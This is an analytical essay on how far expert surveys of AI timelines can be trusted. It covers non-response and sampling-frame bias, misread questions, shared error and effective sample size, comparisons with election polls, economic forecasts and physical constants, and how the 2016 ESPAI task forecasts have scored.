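Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that a 15% response rate is typical or high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but its estimate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, which was 53% larger than the 2023 wave, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons are a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts ran a careless survey, but they are little help in estimating R − N, which could be large or small in all of these surveys.

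The better evidence comes from 2023, when the team looked up demographic details for many people who had not replied and compared response rates across groups. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of it. Most other groups responded at similar rates.

Women made up around a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate cannot move the average far. They responded at 66% of the overall rate, which would make them 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if their average probability for 2047 differed from men's by 20 points, the aggregate would shift by only 0.7 points. Grace reports that women generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad, which does not imply an earlier or a later date.

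The shortfall in the Asian group probably matters more, and it makes the published date too late. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America. Suppose the Asian group made up half of the people invited and gave a probability for 2047 that was 20 points higher than everyone else's. They would then be 42% of the respondents instead of 50%, and the published probability would be 1.6 points too low. That corresponds to an error of about a year and a half in the date, roughly the same as the sampling margin. An analyst can correct this kind of error by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

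Weighting cannot correct for a difference in opinion between people in the same group who replied and those who didn't, because researchers can often find a person's university online but usually not their view of AI timelines. Grace's main argument against such a difference is that people could hardly choose whether to reply based on their opinions, because the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people left after seeing the questions. About 15% left without answering any, 95% of those who answered at least one reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

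She is mostly defending the survey's results on extinction risk, where her argument is strong. The invitation did not mention risk, and the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not produce it. The invitation offers less protection against selection bias in the timelines, because it mentioned "the future of AI progress", which is what the HLMI question is about. A researcher excited by rapid progress may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on that topic than one who finds such speculation silly. Splitting the HLMI dates by how much thought respondents had given the subject would be a more relevant check.

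Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that about 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. She thinks that figure is unlikely, and that the effect on the results would be small even if it were right. Ten percent of the non-respondents is 8.5% of everyone invited. If those people were sceptics who would have given HLMI by 2047 a 20% chance, the published 50% would be about 2.6 points too high, and the HLMI date two or three years too early. That error would be small compared with the others in this section, but slightly larger than the widest possible sampling margin.

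Known differences in who responded therefore make the published date too late, while refusals by sceptics would make it too early. Each effect could easily shift the date by a few years, and nobody has measured how much they offset each other.

### Who gets an invitation

The formula for non-response covers only people on the invitation list, which probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, the ones that build the most capable systems. If the 2024 team is right that these companies publish less and less at the academic venues, the problem may be getting worse with each wave.

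The missing researchers might be expected to bring the date forward, because they see results before publication and the heads of their companies expect human-level AI very soon. Murphy and colleagues summarise company leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but one statement they quote gives a later range. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something that could reasonably be called AGI in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range.

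Chief executives are not a random sample of company staff, however, and they have investors and recruits to impress. LEAP is a better test because its panel includes people who work in the industry. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. They caution that the groups are small, so modest differences could have gone undetected. The industry group also includes people from outside the frontier companies. I think a fuller list would probably give a somewhat earlier date, but the evidence is thin.

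Underrepresenting frontier-company researchers might not move the average much by itself. If they should be 10% of the sample but are only 5%, and their probability for 2047 is 30 percentage points above everyone else's, the aggregate is about 1.5 points too low. The loss of information may be more serious. If some of these researchers know about unpublished results that would change other people's minds, leaving them out affects the forecast far out of proportion to their share of the population, and an equal-weight average would give their answers too little weight even if they all replied.

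AI Impacts has some evidence that the choice of academic venue makes little difference to survey answers. In 2023 it expanded its survey from two venues to six, and respondents from the four new venues answered much as respondents from the original two did. But all of them had chosen to publish, so this does not show how people who don't publish would answer.

AI researchers may also not be the right population to survey. Grace and colleagues point out that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Murphy and colleagues also put their questions to superforecasters, who predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, with no detectable difference in the rest. Some of the differences were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Adding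 company researchers and adding professional forecasters would thus probably move a forecast in opposite directions.

### What respondents think the question is

A dispute about LEAP in November 2025 shows how a precise interval can surround a number that readers misinterpret. The panel's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the questionnaire had instead asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress.

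A predicted vote share differs from the probability of an outcome. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario answers 23%, whether or not they think the panel will be right. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert's answer of 23% is the average of the vote shares that he or she considers possible. The chance that at least half of the panel will choose "rapid" then cannot exceed 46%, because a 46% chance of a 50% share already contributes 23 points to the average. That chance could also be zero, if the expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The answer equals the expert's probability for the rapid scenario only in special cases, such as when the expert expects the whole panel to agree on what happened and to be right.

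A separate problem is that panelists have to choose the "best match" among the three scenarios, even if none of them fits well. A world that falls short of the rapid scenario but is closer to it than to the moderate one counts as rapid. So even if the answers were probabilities, 23% would not be the probability of the events described in the rapid scenario.

Murphy and colleagues describe their question inconsistently in the original report. In one place they say that respondents forecast what the average panelist will say in 2030, and in a note they say that they asked for the probability that panelists will choose each scenario. Respondents may also have been unsure what the question meant. Some probably predicted how the panel would vote, and others probably gave their own probability for each scenario, in which case the average mixes two quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute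 has since revised the report, which now describes the 23% as a share of panelists.

The original report also gives 95% confidence intervals for these averages. The general public's average was 26%, with an interval from 25.5% to 26.4%, and the experts' average was 23%, with an interval from 22.1% to 23.7%. Taken at face value, the first interval means that the public's probability of rapid AI progress was known to within half a percentage point.

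The intervals look too narrow even as measures of sampling error. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 339 answers, a 95% interval should extend about 1.6 points either side of the average, but the published one extends only 0.8. The middle half of the public's answers ran from 12% to 35%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that spread, an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 5,500 people, but LEAP's public sample has about 1,400. Both intervals extend about one standard error either side of the average, whereas a 95% interval should extend about two. They may be mislabelled, or the team's weighting of the answers may have affected them. Correcting this would roughly double their width, which would still be very small compared with the uncertainty over what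 the averages mean.

Most survey questions are less complicated than this one, but they carry the same risk. AI Impacts tries to reduce it by having test respondents think aloud as they take the survey, to learn how they interpret each question. This should catch gross misunderstandings, but the gap between HLMI and FAOL persisted through four waves despite this testing.

### The errors side by side

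The table lists these errors, with the sampling error of the 2023 HLMI date in the first row for comparison. The figures for non-response and for missing company researchers depend on the assumptions above, so they show only what is plausible. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some errors twice. For example, a respondent who misreads "occupation" contributes both to the gap between HLMI and FAOL and to the general problem of misunderstood questions. Analysts' choices of fit and aggregation would add further error, and Adamczewski found that these choices could move the headline date by decades.

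| Source of error | Size | Likely effect on the published forecast | Would a larger sample help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | At most a little over 2 years either way | None on average | Yes |
| Years or probabilities | 17 years between formats (2040 or 2057) | Unknown | No, but more formats would |
| HLMI or FAOL | 69 years (2047 or 2116) | HLMI too early, FAOL too late, or both | No, but tests of the wording would |
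| Fewer replies from people who studied in Asia | About 1.5 years, if they are half of those invited and 20 points higher | Too late | No, but weighting would |
| Sceptics who decline to reply | 2 to 3 years, if they are a tenth of non-respondents and 30 points lower | Too early | Only through a higher response rate |
| Too few frontier-company researchers | About 1.5 years, if the sample has half as many as it should and they are 30 points higher | Probably too late | Only if the invitations reach them |
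| Misunderstood question (LEAP's scenarios) | A reported 23% could mean anything from a 0% to a 46% chance of a majority for "rapid" | Unknown | No |

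## Why shared error does not shrink as the sample grows

Sampling error is the only error in the table above that a larger sample is certain to reduce. Some short algebra shows why, and also shows that a small amount of shared error can make a published interval far too narrow.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose n people estimate a quantity that has a true value, such as a date or a share of the vote. Write the error of respondent i as

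eᵢ = b + uᵢ

where b is the shared error, the same for everyone who answers that question, and uᵢ is the individual error, which is independent of b and of everyone else's. In the thermometer example, b was two degrees and the individual errors were typically about one degree.

On any single question, b is just a number. To say how large such numbers usually are, one has to imagine many questions of the same kind, each with its own b. Call the variance of b across those questions τ², and the variance of the individual errors σ². (This assumes that b averages zero over many questions. If researchers consistently lean one way, τ² should be the mean of b², which counts the lean as well.)

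The average of the n answers has the error

b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

The shared part survives intact, because adding up n copies of b and dividing by n gives b again. The individual errors partly cancel. Their sum has a variance of nσ², since the variances of independent quantities add, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². That leaves σ²/n, so

variance of the average's error = τ² + σ²/n

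If the sample grows a hundredfold, the second term falls to a hundredth of its size, but the first term, τ², does not change. The variance therefore stays above τ² however many people answer.

The same two variances give the error correlation. Two respondents' errors have only b in common, so their covariance is τ², while each error has a variance of τ² + σ². Dividing one by the other gives

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

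If two degrees is a typical fault for that kind of thermometer, the readers in the example have a ρ of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

### How many independent respondents a sample is worth

A survey with correlated errors is only as accurate as some smaller survey with independent ones. To find the size of the smaller survey, imagine m people whose errors have the same total variance, τ² + σ², but nothing in common. Their average has a variance of (τ² + σ²)/m. Setting this equal to τ² + σ²/n and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

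effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. For the thermometer readers, 1/ρ is 1.25, so a crowd of any size provides no more information than 1.25 readings from separate thermometers.

The result goes back to the literature on combining expert opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose errors have a joint probability distribution, focusing on the normal case. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on the precision such a set can reach. A follow-up in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), examines how much information one more expert adds when their errors correlate with those of the experts already consulted. Under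 the formula above, with ρ = 0.05, the second respondent adds about 0.9 of an independent respondent, the 20th about a quarter, and the 100th less than 0.03.

The table gives the effective sample size for several values of ρ and several actual sample sizes, including the numbers of people who answered the HLMI question in 2016 and 2023.

| Respondents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
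| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 259 (HLMI, 2016) | 72 | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,714 (HLMI, 2023) | 95 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 20 | 5 |

AI Impacts collected 6.6 times as many HLMI answers in 2023 as in 2016. If the correlation between any two respondents' errors (ρ) is 0.05, the extra answers add only about as much information as one more independent respondent would, and they reduce the true standard error by 3%. If the answers were equally spread in both waves, the bootstrapped interval would shrink by about 60%, because it treats respondents as independent.

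The true standard error is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the naive one, which assumes independence. For the 1,714 HLMI answers of 2023, this factor is about nine if ρ is 0.05 and about four if ρ is 0.01. The sampling margin around the 50% point was about 1.4 percentage points either way on realistic assumptions, so the full margin would be about 13 points in the first case and 6 in the second. These margins measure error relative to the best estimate that the evidence of the time allowed, since HLMI itself will either arrive by 2047 or not. Near 2047 the curve rises by about one point a year, so 13 points corresponds to more than a decade.

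Some respondents share more error than others. Two students from one laboratory probably share more than a roboticist in Seoul and a statistician in Toronto. If everyone's errors have the same variance, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs, so a survey can gain precision by recruiting people who err differently. Suppose 100 AI researchers and 100 people from another field each have a ρ of 0.05 within their own group and no correlation with the other group. Together they provide as much precision as about 34 independent respondents, whereas AI researchers alone could never provide more than 20 would. In practice the two groups would read some of the same news, so the gain would be smaller.

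### What the spread of answers cannot show

It would be convenient to estimate τ² from the survey itself, in the way that the bootstrap estimates sampling error, but the answers to a single question don't contain the information. Each answer equals the truth plus b plus that person's individual error. The average equals the truth plus b plus the average individual error. Subtract one from the other, and both the truth and b drop out:

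answerᵢ − average = uᵢ − (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

Every measure of spread depends only on the differences between answers. The standard deviation, the disagreement band and the bootstrapped ribbon would therefore be the same whether the shared error b were zero, ten years or fifty. Only the average contains b, added to the unknown true date. An average answer of 2047 is consistent with a true date of 2047 and no shared error, or with a true date of 2067 and everyone answering 20 years too early. A larger sample estimates this sum more precisely but does not separate the true date from the shared error.

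The standard deviation of the answers therefore estimates only σ, so the naive standard error is slightly smaller than in the comparison above, and the factor for a ρ of 0.05 rises from 9.3 to about 9.6.

When experts agree, σ is small. They may agree because the evidence is good and they have all read it correctly, or because they all rely on the same bad evidence, and it is impossible to tell which from their answers alone.

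Agreement among experts could be evidence of accuracy if someone showed, on many past questions, that experts who agreed closely were also closer to the truth. This is plausible in some fields, since difficult questions may increase both the disagreement among experts and the error they share. But a reader can't infer it without a record of outcomes.

### Why AI researchers are likely to err together

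AI researchers learned the subject from similar courses and textbooks, and the ESPAI invites people who passed peer review at a handful of venues, so respondents are likely to share ideas about which problems are hard and which methods don't work. When researchers misjudge how hard a problem is, they pass the misjudgement on to their students, who then appear in the survey as separate respondents.

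Respondents also follow the same papers, product launches and benchmark results. If a widely used benchmark overstates what systems can do, for example because its test questions leaked into the training data, everyone who relies on it will be too optimistic. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the survey's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Researchers who had each relied on separate evidence would be unlikely to shift so far in one direction in about 15 months. The shift suggests that shared news drives a good part of the average, though it doesn't show which set of answers was closer to the truth.

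Forecasts can influence one another too. Respondents in 2023 may well have seen the results of earlier waves, and someone with no firm view could reasonably start from the published forecast. This would reduce disagreement without adding any information.

Other shared errors come from events that haven't happened yet. A war that cuts off the supply of chips, or a new method that makes training far cheaper, would change the date of HLMI and leave every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction. Surveying a broader mix of people could reduce errors that come from shared training and reading, but it would help much less with surprises, because economists and professional forecasters would mostly miss the same ones.

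### When the average of many guesses is accurate

The usual argument for large surveys is that averaging removes the noise in individual guesses, as when a crowd guesses the number of sweets in a jar. Grace and colleagues make this argument cautiously, and the algebra supports it up to a point. A typical respondent has a mean squared error of τ² + σ², and averaging removes nearly all of σ² but leaves τ². With a ρ of 0.05, this eliminates about 95% of the squared error, so the average has a typical error 22% as large as an individual's. The aggregate forecast is therefore a better choice than the opinion of one randomly chosen researcher.

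If the 1,714 respondents' errors were independent, the average's typical error would be 1/√1714 of an individual's, or about 2.4%. The sampling interval is calculated as if this were true, so its width is right only if the average is about 41 times as accurate as a typical respondent. If shared error leaves the average only four or five times as accurate, as it could, the interval is much too narrow.

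The interval is about right only if τ² is small compared with σ²/n, which means that ρ must be well below 1/n. With 1,714 respondents, 1/n is about 0.0006, and a ρ of that size makes the true standard error 1.4 times the naive one. The requirement becomes stricter as the survey grows, so a ρ that has little effect in a panel of ten can account for most of the error in a survey of thousands.

When people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their errors mostly cancel out if they can see the whole jar, make different kinds of mistakes and don't confer. If the jar has a false bottom, nearly all of them will guess too high, and adding more people will bring the average closer to the same wrong number. Forecasting HLMI is more like guessing with the false bottom, because nobody can see how much work remains between current systems and machines that can do every task.

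### Election polls

Shared error is easiest to measure where many groups estimate the same quantity and the answer then becomes public. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 elections for US senator, state governor and president between 1998 and 2014, counting each state's presidential vote separately. All the polls date from the last three weeks of a campaign, when few voters still change their minds. The paper measured each poll's error as the Republican share of support for the two main parties in the poll minus the Republican share of the actual two-party vote.

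| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Elections | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Typical error expected from random sampling (points) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Typical error found (points) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 95% intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average size of the shared error (points) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The coverage figures don't depend on a model. More than a quarter of the 95% intervals for Senate and governor's races did not contain the actual result, when only 5% should have missed it.

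Excess error could come from polls that are individually noisier than random samples, or from polls that all miss in the same direction. Averaging the polls within each election should cancel most of the noise but not a shared miss. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did this, the averages still missed by much more than simulated averages of perfect random samples did. Simulated polls with twice the normal variance could not reproduce the misses either, particularly in Senate and governor's races.

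They then estimated both parts with a statistical model that gives each election its own shared error, lets that error change over time, and allows for extra scatter among the polls. When they ran the model on simulated polls with no shared error, its estimates of shared error averaged only 0.2 points, so the method itself does not create the effect. Changing the model's starting assumptions moved the estimates of shared error by at most 0.2 points, although one alternative raised the estimated scatter by up to 0.7 points.

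In the model, individual polls vary around the shared error with a standard deviation of 2.8 points for Senate races, 2.7 for governor's races and 2.2 for presidential races. If the shared errors are roughly normal, these results imply that ρ for whole polls is about 0.5 for Senate and governor's races and about 0.3 for presidential races. An average of polls in one race, however many there are, is then no more accurate than an average of two or three independent polls. The larger scatter from the alternative assumptions would raise that limit to between about three and five.

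For individual voters ρ is far smaller, because one person's answer is very noisy. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, so in a close race the answers have a standard deviation of about 50 points, while the shared error in a typical Senate race is about 2.6 points (a root mean square, which is larger than the average in the table). That gives a ρ below 0.003. Even so, tens of thousands of interviews give an estimate no more precise than about 360 independent voters would.

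By the same calculation, if AI researchers' shared error on the probability of HLMI by 2047 were only as large as that of Senate polls, the 95% margin would be a little over 5 points either way, nearly four times the margin from sampling alone.

There are good reasons to expect AI researchers to do worse than that. Voters report their own intentions a few weeks before acting on them, while AI researchers predict something decades away that none of them controls. Pollsters also learn from frequent elections. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no consistent lean towards either party in polling errors across all the elections, and they point out that pollsters have strong motives to notice and correct one. Forecasters of HLMI have not had the chance to make such corrections.

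The suggested causes of shared polling error have close parallels in AI surveys. Polling organisations miss the same hard-to-reach people, use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, and correct for non-response in similar ways, so an unexpected turnout makes all their polls wrong together. Response rates in US polling fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, but the shared error showed no consistent rise. This is more encouraging for AI Impacts because it supports the view that a low response rate is not disastrous in itself, though pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which may have hidden some of the damage.

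Errors also carried over from one race to another. The shared errors for different offices in the same state had correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. In 2016, after the period of the study, Donald Trump beat the forecasts by about two points nationally and won nearly all the key swing states, although the *New York Times* had given Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning the day before the election. Forecasters who treated errors in different states as independent would have thought so many misses almost impossible. AI surveys have the same problem when they ask about many milestones, because an error about the general pace of progress affects all of them. Thirty correct forecasts may therefore be much weaker evidence than thirty independent successes.

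The split between shared error and scatter is less certain than the coverage figures. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. However, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues report similar results without the time trend, and the typical error hardly changed between a month and a week before the vote. Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, made the model more flexible over time to apply it to 5,240 polls of German national elections.

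Shirani-Mehr and colleagues want pollsters to add the average shared error of past elections to their reported margins. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, presents their model as a way to calculate a "total margin of error". This is sensible for polling, which has hundreds of comparable elections to learn from. AI surveys have far fewer resolved questions, and most of those cover much nearer dates than the HLMI forecasts do.

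### Economic forecasts

Elections show how large shared error can be over a few weeks. Economic forecasting is closer to the AI case, because the forecasters look further ahead and events can overtake them. Economists have often used disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty, since surveys make it easy to measure. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, worked out what this leaves out. They split each forecast error into a common shock, which hits everyone, and an individual one, and derived the relation

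uncertainty of the forecast = disagreement + perceived variance of future common shocks

Disagreement is therefore a good substitute for uncertainty only when forecasters expect common shocks to be small. Whether they do depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead they are looking. Over one quarter there is little time for an oil crisis or a bank failure, so disagreement may account for most of the uncertainty, but over several years many such shocks can accumulate.

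Suppose, for illustration, that disagreement has a variance of 1 at every horizon and that each year adds independent common shocks with a variance of 0.1. Common shocks then make up 9% of the total variance after one year and 67% after twenty. Disagreement is least informative about uncertainty for forecasts like the HLMI one, which looks 24 years ahead in a field that changes quickly.

To test their relation, Lahiri and Sheng needed to measure each forecaster's uncertainty as well as the disagreement among forecasters. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economic forecasters who assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes instead of giving a single figure. The spread of one person's probabilities measures that person's uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng report direct evidence for the relation. In LEAP, disagreement made up 51% of the total variance, so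 an analyst who looked only at disagreement would have missed the other 49%.

The method measures only the variance that forecasters *perceive*, a limitation that matters a great deal for AI. If they all underestimate the chance of a shock, their stated uncertainty is too low as well. The method also deals with future shocks, whereas AI researchers may share a misconception about the present, or all misread a question. The available horizons are short, too. *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, measured individual uncertainty and disagreement separately in a European Central Bank survey, at horizons from one to five years. Five years is about a fifth of the time to the 2023 HLMI date.

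### Physical constants

Physicists who measure a constant of nature do not have to allow for future shocks, because the constant does not change. They also know about shared error, which they call systematic error, and try to include it in the uncertainty they report. Their record shows how well experts estimate an error that their own data cannot reveal.

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants. They found that reported uncertainties were consistently too small, and compared this pattern with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge how sure they are. For example, the recommended value for the magnetic moment of the proton rose between 1969 and 1973 by nearly four times the combined standard error of the two values. If the stated errors had been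 right, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 7,000 comparisons. Henrion and Fischhoff also thought that any allowance for systematic error unavoidably involves some subjective judgement.

Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, described how a laboratory often bases its stated error on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating an observation with the same apparatus is like adding respondents to the same survey. The scatter of the results gives an estimate of the random error, σ, but a fault in the apparatus shifts every result equally and so does not add to the scatter. The fault becomes visible only when another laboratory measures the same constant with different equipment. In such comparisons, the results differed by many times the stated errors.

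Independent laboratories can also influence one another. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the value physicists now accept, probably because experimenters look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with earlier work and stop looking once it agrees. Physicists have called this "intellectual phase locking". Anyone who judged the accuracy of those measurements by how closely they agreed would have trusted them too much, and AI forecasts that start from a date given in a published survey could mislead readers in the same way.

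Better instruments and statistics have not removed the problem. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If errors followed the normal distribution, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by at least five times their stated standard error about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Differences that large were up to 100,000 times more frequent, or more than one comparison in twenty in the worst case.

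These studies are weaker evidence about shared error than the polls are. A laboratory that understates its random error will also disagree with others too often, and the two causes can't be told apart from the figures. The size of the physicists' errors is also no guide to the size of errors in HLMI forecasts, since 17 kilometres per second is less than 0.01% of the speed of light, while the forecasts could be wrong by decades. But physicists made their intervals too narrow even though they tried to allow for systematic error, and the ESPAI ribbon makes no allowance for it.

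## How the 2016 forecasts have scored

The HLMI forecasts may stay untestable for decades, but AI Impacts also asked the 2016 respondents about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of these within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so the tasks provide the longest record of how ESPAI forecasts have turned out.

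### Scoring one milestone

One task was to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. A grader first has to decide whether AI could do this by a chosen date. The survey's definition counts a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded laboratory would need under a year to get AI to do it, whether or not any laboratory tries. Because the work might take most of that year, someone grading in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, should use the forecast for five and a half years.

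Respondents who answered in years gave median forecasts for the essay of 2, 7 and 15 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4.2 passes close to all three points and gives a 38% probability at five and a half years. A straight line between the first two points gives the same figure.

The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, averaged over all the tasks. The essay task contributes (0.38 − 0)², or 0.14, if AI could not yet write the essay, and (0.38 − 1)², or 0.38, if it could. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

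Coverage, a separate check, is the share of tasks that become feasible between the 10% and 90% points of their forecasts. If the forecasts are well calibrated, that share should be about 80%, with about 10% of tasks becoming feasible sooner and about 10% later. The essay's range runs from 2018 to 2031, so an essay that first met the standard in 2023 would fall inside it.

The result also depends on which forecast the grader uses. The medians above come from one question format and put the even-chance date at 2023. The published aggregate pools both formats and puts that date 9.6 years out, in 2026. Only 42 people answered about the essay, so each format's median comes from about 21 people.

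### Levermore's score of 0.21

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore graded all 32 tasks as of February 2023. He used only the answers given in years, because the earliest date in the other format was still three years away. He counted a task as met only if someone had publicly shown an AI system doing it. He rounded probabilities instead of fitting curves. Each went down to the highest of the 10%, 50% and 90% points whose date had passed, or up to 10% if none had, so the essay's 38% became 10%.

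He judged that AI had met 10 tasks and not the other 22, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. His rounding puts 24 tasks at 10%, of which six had happened, seven at 50%, of which three had happened, and one at 90%, which had also happened. The score is therefore

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

His first version gave 0.19. After readers objected, he changed StarCraft from met to unmet, and the task of explaining a game-playing program's moves from unmet to met. The StarCraft change made no difference, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The whole increase came from the other task, which he had at 10% and whose score rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

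The table compares the revised score with alternatives. The first four figures are Levermore's, and the last two come from simple arithmetic on his judgements.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Respondents' medians | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Respondents' dates shuffled at random among the tasks (one draw) | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
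| 28% for every task | 0.22 |

Levermore concluded that the experts did fairly well and that readers should trust their other forecasts slightly more. He added that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

He estimated that respondents expected about nine of the 32 tasks, or 28%, to have happened. I find it sobering that someone who gave every task that same 28%, from a poker program to a bestselling novel, would have scored almost as well as the respondents did (last row of the table). Their judgements about which tasks would come first therefore added very little to the score. Those judgements had some value, since interpolating between the medians gives an average probability of 37% for the tasks that happened and 25% for those that did not. But the respondents also gave high probabilities to some tasks that did not happen, and the penalty for those misses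 cancelled most of the gain.

The comparison with shifted dates is also weaker than it looks. Applying the same rounding rule to the shifted dates gives scores of about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, so shifting the dates may worsen the score less than Levermore reports. The shuffled score comes from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

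Levermore counted ten tasks met against nine expected, which suggests that respondents judged the overall pace well. They judged progress in particular areas less well. He found that AI had moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Errors like these largely cancel out in the total, but they still affect forecasts for individual tasks.

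### Six early and six late

Later in 2023, the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the year AI first did each task with the year by which respondents had given it a 50% chance of doing so. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and saw no consistent bias. Only the video game Angry Birds fell outside its range, as respondents had been 90% sure AI would master it by then. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling" and was especially struck by the forecast for essay writing, a task he judged AI to have first done in 2023, exactly as forecast.

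Alexander lists the same completed tasks as Levermore, plus the essay, but the two had discussed the difficult cases, so his list isn't independent confirmation. By a strict count of the dates in his table, six tasks came sooner than forecast and eight came later or were overdue, though three of those eight were late by a year or less. This doesn't affect his conclusion, since a split of six and eight is no evidence of bias either.

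The essay forecast was less accurate than he suggests. It was exactly right in one question format, but the published aggregate, which pooled the formats, was 2026, about three years too late. An analyst should choose which forecast to grade before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise it is easy to pick the more flattering one without noticing.

### Disputes over what counts

Several of the judgements could reasonably have gone the other way:

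- **Speech transcription.** The task was to transcribe speech in a variety of accents, in a noisy environment, as well as a typical person. Levermore counted it as met on the strength of Whisper, an OpenAI system that OpenAI described as approaching human accuracy in English. One reader tried it on a noisy, accented recording and thought a typical person would have done better.
- **StarCraft.** An AI had to beat the best human players at least half of the time, given only video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players by 2019 but not the champions, and it did not work from screen images. Its developers had also limited how fast it could act, and another reader argued that without this handicap it could have beaten anyone.
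- **Python code.** The system had to write code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models had seen quicksort programs in their training data, which arguably breaks that condition. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives when someone uses it, and counted the task as met.

Counting transcription as unmet would lower the score from 0.21 to 0.19, and counting the essay as met would raise it to 0.24. Across Levermore's own range of 7 to 15 completed tasks, the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34 if the doubtful tasks are all ones that he had at 10%. A score of 0.14 would be very good, while 0.34 would be much worse than forecasting 50% for every task.

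Many of these disputes come from the word "feasible". A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task may also be feasible without one if the laboratories haven't tried it. For example, Levermore thought nobody had beaten the best human players at Angry Birds mainly because no major laboratory had made a serious attempt. If a laboratory could have beaten them within a year, respondents were right about the only task that Alexander counts as outside its range.

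Graders who require a public demonstration will therefore tend to make respondents look too optimistic. Graders who instead guess what a laboratory could do if it tried let their own opinions about AI affect how they score the respondents' forecasts. AI Impacts could avoid the problem by asking when someone will publicly demonstrate a task, but respondents would then also have to predict the laboratories' choices.

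### What had not yet resolved in 2023

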